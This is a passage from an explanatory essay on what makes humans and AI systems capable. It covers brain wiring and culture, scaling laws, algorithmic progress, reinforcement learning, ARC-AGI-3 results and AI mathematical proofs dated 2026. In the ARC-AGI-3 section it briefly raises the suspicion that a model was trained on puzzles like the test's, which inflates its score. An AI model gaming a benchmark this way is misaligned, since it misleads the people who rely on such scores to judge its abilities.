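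The model by Kanari and colleagues shows which neurons could connect to each other. They placed the neurons evenly and chose the model's connections at random from all the places where fibres came close enough to touch. A comparison with mice also cannot show what separates humans from apes, since monkeys and chimpanzees may share some of these features. Schmidt and Polleux give the same warning about most of the research on human neurons.

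Experiments with human genes come closer to showing that a change in the brain's wiring can improve learning. Humans have an extra, shortened copy, called *SRGAP2C*, of a gene that controls how synapses form. When Schmidt, Polleux and their colleagues gave mice this copy, the animals grew more connections between parts of the cortex and learned more quickly to tell textures apart with their whiskers.

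Having more neurons can also help. Another gene found only in humans, *ARHGAP11B*, makes the developing brain produce more of them. Xing and colleagues (2021) reported that mice with this gene had a larger cortex and more flexible memories. Neither kind of mouse came anywhere near an ape's abilities, so these experiments identify possible causes but don't show how much each contributed in human evolution.

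### Knowledge that outlasts a brain

In Joseph Henrich's theory, much of the difference lies outside the individual brain. People copy useful methods from one another, improve them slightly and pass them on, until a group has tools that no member could have invented alone. The marooned explorers who starved are one of his examples.

Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson have discussed another case, that of the Inuit of north-western Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and most knowledgeable members. The survivors could no longer make kayaks or bows and arrows, and went without them for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived from around Baffin Island and taught them how. The group lost these skills and regained them without any change in their brains.

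Culture cannot be the whole explanation, because apes raised among people do not develop human abilities. The bonobo had much the same lessons as the child but learned much less. Cantlon and Piantadosi therefore say that cultural theories explain why greater intelligence became useful but not what changed in the brain. Henrich partly answers this by arguing that as useful knowledge built up, natural selection favoured people who were better at learning it. On this account, culture helped make brains larger, and larger brains then made more culture possible.

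### How much size explains

The theories partly answer different questions, one of which is why a child can learn things that an ape cannot. Brain size probably matters a good deal here, if size means the number of neurons in the cortex. Humans have more of these neurons than any other species with a reliable count, which explains why elephants are not more intelligent than humans despite their larger brains. But humans have only about twice as many as gorillas. A twofold difference could produce language and science only if there is a threshold of the kind that Cantlon and Piantadosi propose, or if wiring, social skill and a long childhood also contribute.

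People today can do much more than people could 100,000 years ago. Accumulated knowledge, together with the larger populations that preserve it, is a much better explanation than brain size, which has hardly increased and so explains almost none of the difference.

The most useful study for the first question would compare apes and children with equal capacity. Researchers would measure how fast each learns and how much each remembers, using tasks without people or words, such as sequences of coloured shapes. They would then pair apes with children, probably very young ones, who had the same scores, and repeat Herrmann's social tests, with apes giving the cues to apes where possible. If the children's social lead disappeared, general capacity would be the better explanation. If the children stayed far ahead, humans must have a special talent for learning from others.

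That experiment could not show whether the extra capacity comes from more neurons or from better connections. To find out, researchers could give one group of mice the gene that adds neurons, another the gene that adds connections, and a third both, then test all three groups on the same wide range of tasks. Primates would provide stronger evidence, but producing monkeys with more human-like brains raises serious ethical objections.

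## What size, data and training method have each added to AI

The most systematic experiments on what makes AI models capable vary a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. These experiments produced the scaling laws that the first view relies on.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models at OpenAI, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. With enough text and training time, the error was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so ten times as many parameters cut the error by about 16 percent. The shape of the network, such as whether it had many thin layers or a few wide ones, made little difference.

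Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times as much computation to make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, disagreed. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that size and text should grow at about the same rate. Their formula for the average error per token is

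L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too little text. The constant 1.69 estimates how unpredictable text is in itself, which no model can improve on. For Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

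L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. It took nearly as much computation to train, yet its predicted error is higher, at about 1.99, and Chinchilla beat it on most tests. Chinchilla's advantage came from dividing the computation better between model size and the amount of training text.

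Now make Chinchilla ten times larger and give it ten times as much text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so it grows a hundredfold:

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The total error falls by only 6 percent, but the part that a better model could remove falls by half, from 0.25 to 0.12. Raising e, about 2.718, to the power L gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same uncertainty, on average, as the model has. That number is 6.9 for the smaller model and 6.1 for the larger one, and it would be about 5.4 even for a perfect model.

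These constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) recovered much of the data from Hoffmann's published graphs and found that the formula fitted the data badly. Its own fit raises the constant from 1.69 to 1.82 and gives errors of about 1.97 and 1.89 for the two models above. Size and data still reduce error in much the same way, but less of it can be removed. Both fits use models far smaller than today's largest, so the constant is a poor guide to where improvement will end.

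Developers no longer follow Hoffmann's advice closely. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 670 for each parameter it uses at one time. Training a smaller model for longer than the formula recommends costs more, but the model is cheaper to run, which matters more to a company with millions of users.

In *From generative AI to the brain* (2025), the physicist Claudius Gros applies AI scaling laws to people. He notes that training compute grows with the square of a model's size, because a larger model also needs more data. He reasons that someone with a brain twice the normal size would take four times as long to grow up, 60 years instead of 15, and would lag behind other people for most of that time. But a brain twice as large should also do about twice as much computation per second, which would cut the 60 years to 30. Even a 30-year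 childhood would be a serious disadvantage, which gives some support to Carl Shulman's argument that most animals could not sustain large brains.

### From prediction error to ability

We cannot tell from a lower error which new things a model can do, because the error is an average over all kinds of text. Two models can have the same error even though one is better at programming and the other at remembering names.

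Many tasks also require several correct steps. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden jump on the whole task. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) found that many apparent jumps became smooth curves when models received partial credit. The jump is still real for someone who needs the whole task done, and it is hard to predict from a scaling law for prediction error.

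Further training can change what a model does without making it better at predicting ordinary text. For example, training on sample conversations turned models that had only learned to predict text into assistants that most people could use. Even without this training, GPT-3 could pick up tasks from a few examples. Gros therefore goes too far in calling text-prediction models "essentially useless" because they continue a question instead of answering it.

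Researchers therefore need to measure ability separately. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of dozens of tests, and can compare two models that did not take all the same ones. It assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(a − d))

where a is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty and s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50 percent. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores, then sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

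The index is useful for following progress, but its zero point is arbitrary, so a model with 150 points is not 15 percent more intelligent than one with 130. It also measures uneven abilities on a single scale, which critics such as Riemer and Peter would dispute. We cannot tell from a rise in the index whether a larger model, better data or a different training method caused it.

### How fast algorithms improve

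Spending on training runs has been the most visible source of progress. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year. At the same time, researchers have found ways to get the same result with less computation. They usually estimate this gain indirectly. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, the convention is to write

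C = A × T

where C is capability, T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. A is then C divided by T, which means that "algorithms" covers everything that computation does not explain, including cleaner data.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that matching AlexNet at recognising images took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. For text, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with and without particular improvements, and reported the lowest estimates of these gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

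| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | images, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Amodei | leading models, around 2025 | about 4 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | text, 2012–2023 | 2.2 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | text, 2012–2023 | under about 1.5 times |

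Over five years, a gain of 1.5 times a year multiplies to about 8 times, while a gain of 4 times a year multiplies to about 1,000 times. Even the higher figures may understate progress. The 2020 paper argues that 44 could be far too low, because it measures only the reduction in computation needed for an existing ability. Older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of computation to produce a new ability.

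### Do better algorithms need scale?

Gundlach and colleagues started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations in small models and found that these accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding other innovations from published work brought the total to less than 100-fold.

They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer's advantage grew as they increased the computation. To account for this, they revised their estimate of the total gain to 6,930 times, most of it from the change to transformers.

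Suppose an old and a new training method do equally well in a small run, but each time the new method gets 100 times more computation, the old one needs 1,000 times more to keep up (the numbers are invented). The new method is then 10 times more efficient in a run 100 times larger than the first, and 100 times more efficient in a run 10,000 times larger. A laboratory that only did the small run would report no progress. This is why Gundlach and colleagues say that the measured rate of progress depends on the starting point, and that companies with the largest runs gained far more from algorithms than those with small ones.

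*Algorithmic progress in language models* seems to contradict this. It looked for changes over time in the exponents of the scaling law, which would make an advantage grow with scale, and found them negligible. But it fitted a gradual trend to results that many different teams had published, and a single switch from one architecture to another may not appear in such a trend. Gundlach and colleagues trained the competing networks themselves, so their experiment is better evidence on this point, although their figure for the largest models is extrapolated from much smaller ones.

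If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the argument between scale and design is partly misconceived. The transformer was a new architecture, but most of its benefit appeared only in large models, just as a wider road shortens the journey only when there is enough traffic to fill the old one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* expresses the extreme case as

C = min(A, T) × T

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. With A = 10 and T = 5, capability is 25. Doubling A leaves it at 25, because there is not enough computation to use the better algorithm. Raising T to 20 as well takes it to 400.

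Gundlach and colleagues think algorithmic progress might also slow substantially if computation stopped growing, since researchers could neither use methods that need scale nor easily discover them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests another explanation for their finding. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because their companies kept building larger models. If computation became scarce, they might look for methods that work at a fixed size, and find more of them than we would expect from the record so far. We can't tell from the past, because the best-funded laboratories have not yet had to work without growth in computation.

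### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning lets a model improve without a larger network or more human text. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, is a clear example because the company published the method. It took an existing language model and trained it further as follows:

1. Give the model a mathematics or programming problem with an answer that a program can check.
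2. Have it write a group of different attempts, each with its reasoning.
3. Reward the attempts that reach the right answer.
4. Adjust the parameters so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. Repeat with many thousands of problems.

A change in training method raised the score of DeepSeek's model on a mathematics contest from 16 to 71 percent without adding parameters. DeepSeek put the cost of developing R1 from its existing model at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for training that model. So, at least at first, changing the training method improved the model far more per dollar than making it larger would have.

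It is less clear whether this training creates new abilities. A model that solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Reinforcement learning could make that rare success routine without adding a new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) supports this, finding that with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems as the trained ones, or more. But *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that a model trained for longer on more varied problems solved some that the original model did not solve in any of its attempts.

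Both results may be right, since short training could sharpen existing skills and longer training could combine them into new ones. The distinction matters less to users than to theory, because an assistant that succeeds once in 256 tries is of little use unless something can pick out the right answer.

Reinforcement learning needs quick and reliable checks, and it also gives the model little information per attempt. An attempt may be 10,000 tokens long and be marked right or wrong only once, while text prediction corrects the model at every token. Companies are also using much more computation for reinforcement learning as they extend it, which fits Amodei's description of it as one more thing to scale.

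### Thinking for longer

A trained model can also use more inference compute, either by writing out more reasoning before it answers or by making several attempts. Suppose it solves a problem in 40 percent of its attempts. If a program can check the answers, ten attempts will include a correct one 99 percent of the time. Without such a program, the model can take the most common answer. That works well when the wrong answers are all different, but if 45 percent of the attempts make the same mistake, more attempts will make the model more likely to choose that wrong answer.

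The effects of inference compute and reinforcement learning are hard to separate. R1-Zero learned to write longer reasoning during training because longer reasoning earned more reward. Part of its improvement therefore came from using more computation per problem, and training taught it to use that computation well.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, combined these methods. Epoch AI says it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although it was clearly better at mathematics and programming. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gained more by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than it would have by training a larger one, and it did not have time to do the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again once reinforcement learning also needed a lot of compute.

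GPT-5 is evidence against the simplest form of the scale view, that the largest training run always produces the best model. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's version, which includes the training goal and the quality of the data. GPT-5 also reasons for longer than GPT-4.5 when it answers, which shifts some of the computation from training to use. Its developers could also build on experiments and data from earlier models, which the figure for its own training does not include.

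### A game without instructions

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, helped create a test that should be hard to pass by scaling alone. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, most of which ARC Prize keeps secret. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, nobody tells the player the rules or even the aim. The player has to try things, work out what wins and then do it in as few actions as possible. On each level the score is

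(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it gets 25 percent, and if it needs 100, it gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. The human standard at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, so an average person would not score 100 percent either. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

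The scores in this table are from ARC Prize's own tests on unpublished games. A harness is the software that passes each new screen to a model and controls what the model can remember.

| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | standard | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
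| September | GPT-6 Astra | provider's | 99.9% |

If training compute kept growing fourfold or fivefold a year, it would have doubled between March and September. That doubling is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent. However, one company's training runs can grow faster than the average, and a small improvement in each step can have a large effect on a long game.

Practice on similar games may explain part of the rise. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. ARC Prize credits stronger logical reasoning instead. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It recognised the rules of one familiar type of puzzle before making a move, but did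 worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unusual way. This looks more like familiarity with a type of game than a general improvement. However, one private test is weak evidence, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what the training data contained.

### The same model with a better memory

The two scores for Astra are a cleaner comparison, because the parameters were the same in both. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses a long history into a summary.

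OpenAI had already seen the effect of these settings on GPT-5.6 Sol. At the time, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol still had a record of its recent moves but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. When OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise its history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

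Memory also changed how much Astra gained from thinking longer. With the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort to 62.7 percent at the maximum, although it scored 35.2 percent with reasoning switched off. With the provider's harness, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every setting, including with reasoning off. The best run also cost less, at $18,817 for the whole set of games compared with $26,098. In this case, extra inference compute partly made up for a bad memory and was mostly unnecessary with a better one.

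So 37 points of Astra's score came from how the system stores and passes on information, which is architecture in a broad sense. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, which the standard harness removes. Astra itself must also have improved, because Sol had similar settings and still failed most of the public test. OpenAI has not published how much of that improvement came from a larger model, new data or further reinforcement learning.

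Whether 99.9 percent is the fair score depends on what the test is for. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that many reports compare it with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like score is 62.7 percent. But in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every customer, and rejects only software that was made for the test or contains knowledge of its format. The distinction is sensible, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a game when it used software hand-made for that game, and zero on an unfamiliar one. People also keep their train of thought while they play, so there's no obvious reason to prevent a machine from doing the same.

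With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected machines to need more actions than people even after they could finish the games. The result seriously weakens the claim that language models cannot learn something new from little experience. They can, at least within a session, by taking notes and without any change to their parameters. However, the count of actions leaves out everything the model practised in training. The games are also short and follow fixed rules, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

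By 20 November 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 results listed by ARC Prize included 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize doesn't say which harness was used for each result, but the score it lists for GPT-6 matches the one from the run with the provider's harness, so the others may not be standard scores either. The test can no longer separate the best models, and ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended invention and of AI that improves itself.

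Some lighter models are still far behind on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored only 2.6 percent, compared with 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the puzzles do not change as the player acts. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 61.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Size may matter more when a model has to explore, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google also sells as a lighter model, reached 35 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Without knowing the models' sizes and training methods, we cannot tell from these scores how much size matters.

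### Old methods at new scale, new methods at old scale

A proper test would train four models. Two would use the methods of 2020, one with the computation that GPT-3 used and one with the computation of a leading model today. The other two would use today's methods at the same two scales. All four would then take tests written after their training, with the same memory and the same inference compute. Suppose the scores came out like this:

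| | Computation of 2020 | Computation of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2020 | 10 | 40 |
| Methods of 2026 | 30 | 90 |

If scale alone added 30 points, better methods alone added 20, and the two together added 80, the remaining 30 points would come from combining them. Scale would explain most of the gain if the old methods reached 80 at the new scale, and better methods would explain most of it if the new methods reached 80 at the old scale.

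Testing new methods at GPT-3's scale is affordable. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, which a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips could do in about nine days at a realistic speed. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, from 2024, comes close to such a test. It used about a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, yet scored 69 percent on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where GPT-3 had scored 44 percent and random guessing would score 25. But Microsoft trained it partly on text written by other language models, and used language models to help choose much of the rest, so it benefited indirectly from the scale of other models.

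ARC Prize (2025) gives a narrower example. The winning entry in its 2025 contest solved 24 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents each, while Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model at the time, solved 37.6 percent at $2.20 each. The contest entry did well for its cost, but its makers had built it for those puzzles and it could do little else.

Testing old methods at the new scale would cost far more. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy a hundred thousand H100 chips for about a month and produce an outdated model. It would be cheaper to train models with old and new methods at five or six modest sizes and see whether the gap between them widens, as Gundlach and colleagues did with LSTMs and transformers. The same comparison with and without reinforcement learning would show whether the benefit of practice on checkable problems also depends on scale.

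## Is there a ceiling near the human level?

AI could improve through scale and better methods but still level off near the human level. Language models learn mostly from what people have written, so one might expect them to stop improving once they are about as good as their best sources. Hardware is unlikely to cause such a limit, because computers have several advantages over brains.

### Speed, memory and copying

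Nick Bostrom notes in *Superintelligence* that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor performs about two billion steps a second. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, so a signal needs just over a thousandth of a second to cross a human brain. In that time, light in an optical fibre travels about 250 kilometres. The parts of a computer can therefore be much farther apart than the parts of a brain and still exchange signals as quickly.

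Users see only some of this speed, because each token takes a long series of calculations. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, roughly thirty times as fast as a person speaks. Some models can also work with a million tokens at once, the length of several novels, while people can hold only about four unrelated items in mind. But the models don't use every part of a long text equally well.

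Copying may matter most. Training another surgeon takes years, but a company can copy a trained model as many times as its chips allow. Copies can also pool what they learn. During training, thousands of processors run the same model on different pieces of text. Each calculates how its text would change the parameters, and the software averages those changes and applies the result to every copy, so each copy learns from text that only the others have processed. But copies also share faults, so 10,000 of them are less useful than 10,000 equally able people who make different mistakes.

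AlphaZero shows how far practice at machine speed can take a program. Silver and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and had it play against itself. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a program that was already far better than any person. In a match of 1,000 games, the fully trained AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It needed about 44 million practice games, and a person playing ten games a day would take 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero passed humans by practicing far more than they can, and it was a very inefficient learner by François Chollet's measure.

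### Superhuman programs that lose to weak players

A program can be better than people on average without being better in every position. KataGo, a Go program, plays well above the level of the best professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, though it loses to amateurs. The second program lets KataGo surround some of its stones, then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a good amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games with it in 2023, without a computer's help during play.

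Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences: training on examples of the trick, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. A new attacker, mostly using variations on the same trick, won 91 percent of games against the version of KataGo that had trained on examples.

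KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, so these defeats are no sign of a ceiling. But they show that a superhuman system can have a weakness that an amateur can learn to exploit. A human champion who lost this way would study the game and probably avoid repeating the mistake. KataGo's parameters stay fixed until someone retrains it, and even retraining did not remove the weakness.

### How a model can outdo the people it learned from

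AlphaZero learned without human games, but language models learn from people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether such a model can be better than everyone in its training data. They trained a transformer to predict the next move in online games, using only games by players rated 1,000 or lower, who are close to beginners. When the model almost always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability, it reached a rating of about 1,500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,500 scores about 95 percent against one rated 1,000.

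The model improved by averaging out errors, much as a model can do better by answering a question several times and taking the most common answer. If 40 percent of beginners find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six bad moves, a model that always picks the most common move will play the best one every time.

Averaging removes people's mistakes only when those mistakes differ, so it keeps any error that everyone shares, such as the ancient belief in spirits that Silver and Sutton mention. A model trained on chess players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass that rating, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because its data was less varied.

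Search can correct some errors that people share. A program that looks ahead can reject a move that seems natural to everyone but loses ten moves later. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero's network at 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. According to the rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is another way models could go beyond their human sources, because a program that checks proofs can reward a proof that nobody knew in advance. Mathematics is therefore one of the most likely places for this to happen, if it can happen anywhere.

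### Mathematics in late 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI whose answers a program can check. When the test came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the last problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models. Errors in the original problems may have lowered the early scores, but they cannot explain most of a rise this large. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, so results on other problems are better evidence.

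Unsolved problems are harder to prepare for, because the training data can't contain their answers. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of them. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's system found one that does not, a vortex that spirals inwards and reaches infinite speed in a finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the solution, and that translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

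Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from basic axioms. A proof with a gap will fail, even if it sounds convincing. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result.

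OpenAI's flow needs a smooth outside force to push the fluid. The Clay Institute's rules allow this, but the proof did not settle what happens without that force. The result is also poor evidence of what AI can do alone. OpenAI started on the problem after hearing that others were close to a solution, including Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken the same route that he and Alpöge were following with their own AI tools. OpenAI denied accusations that it had used their unpublished work. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution.

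### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems or groups of related problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On average, each result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

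OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI corrected fourteen others. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a proof checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

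Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The low rate of withdrawals, three out of 722, is weak evidence of how many errors remain, because mathematicians had hardly begun to read the papers.

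OpenAI says a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. If so, the papers are much better evidence of what AI can do without human guidance than the Navier–Stokes proof is. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating OpenAI's claim as unverified until other people can run the model and repeat the results.

### The Riemann hypothesis

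The Riemann hypothesis, another of the Clay Institute's seven problems, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann studied a function of complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. He conjectured that, apart from the negative even integers, the function equals zero only at numbers whose real part is 1/2. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed that no zeros have a real part above 7/8. Before that, mathematicians could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

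In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described Claude's failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, during which it improved an estimate of how many zeros satisfy the hypothesis. At the time, Anthropic did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. On 20 November, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean. The proof also covers a wider family of functions. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof of the original hypothesis, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

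Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his own check at the University of Waterloo. Its main steps were:

1. Set out the five theorems as they stand in Lean and explain why they state the hypothesis and its wider form. A valid proof of the wrong statement would be worthless.
2. Scan the files for anything that could smuggle in an unproved assumption.
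3. Compile all 175,187 files.
4. List the axioms on which the theorems depend. There were only three, all standard in Lean.
5. Run everything through Lean's kernel again, then check the 1.5 million definitions and results behind the theorems with a second kernel that other people had written separately.

Everything passed. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but he published the scripts, and Sutherland and others have run their own. On 25 November, a team at Anthropic posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, and six kernels accepted it. A serious error now seems very unlikely.

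Mathematicians trust the proof far more than they understand it. Rubinstein's draft explanation, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. James Maynard of Oxford says in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human fully understands the proof yet. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

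The proof refutes the idea that AI can only repeat its training data, but it is less clear that AI has surpassed human mathematicians. Alpöge has a doctorate from Princeton and steered the project towards a promising approach, although he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. A person without his training might have made no progress with the same model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that, hours after his announcement, another mathematician revealed a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the draft is correct, one person could solve the problem without AI, and Claude's main advantage was speed.

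### Longer tasks and open-ended research

Ability in mathematics may not carry over to work without a proof checker. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, measures something closer to ordinary work. It records how long tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026.

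METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Its earlier figures are also uncertain, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent ones by up to 20 percent. The measure is based on a 50 percent success rate, which most employers would not accept from an employee. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, but an employee's 16-hour task often includes finding out what the customer wants and persuading a colleague to help.

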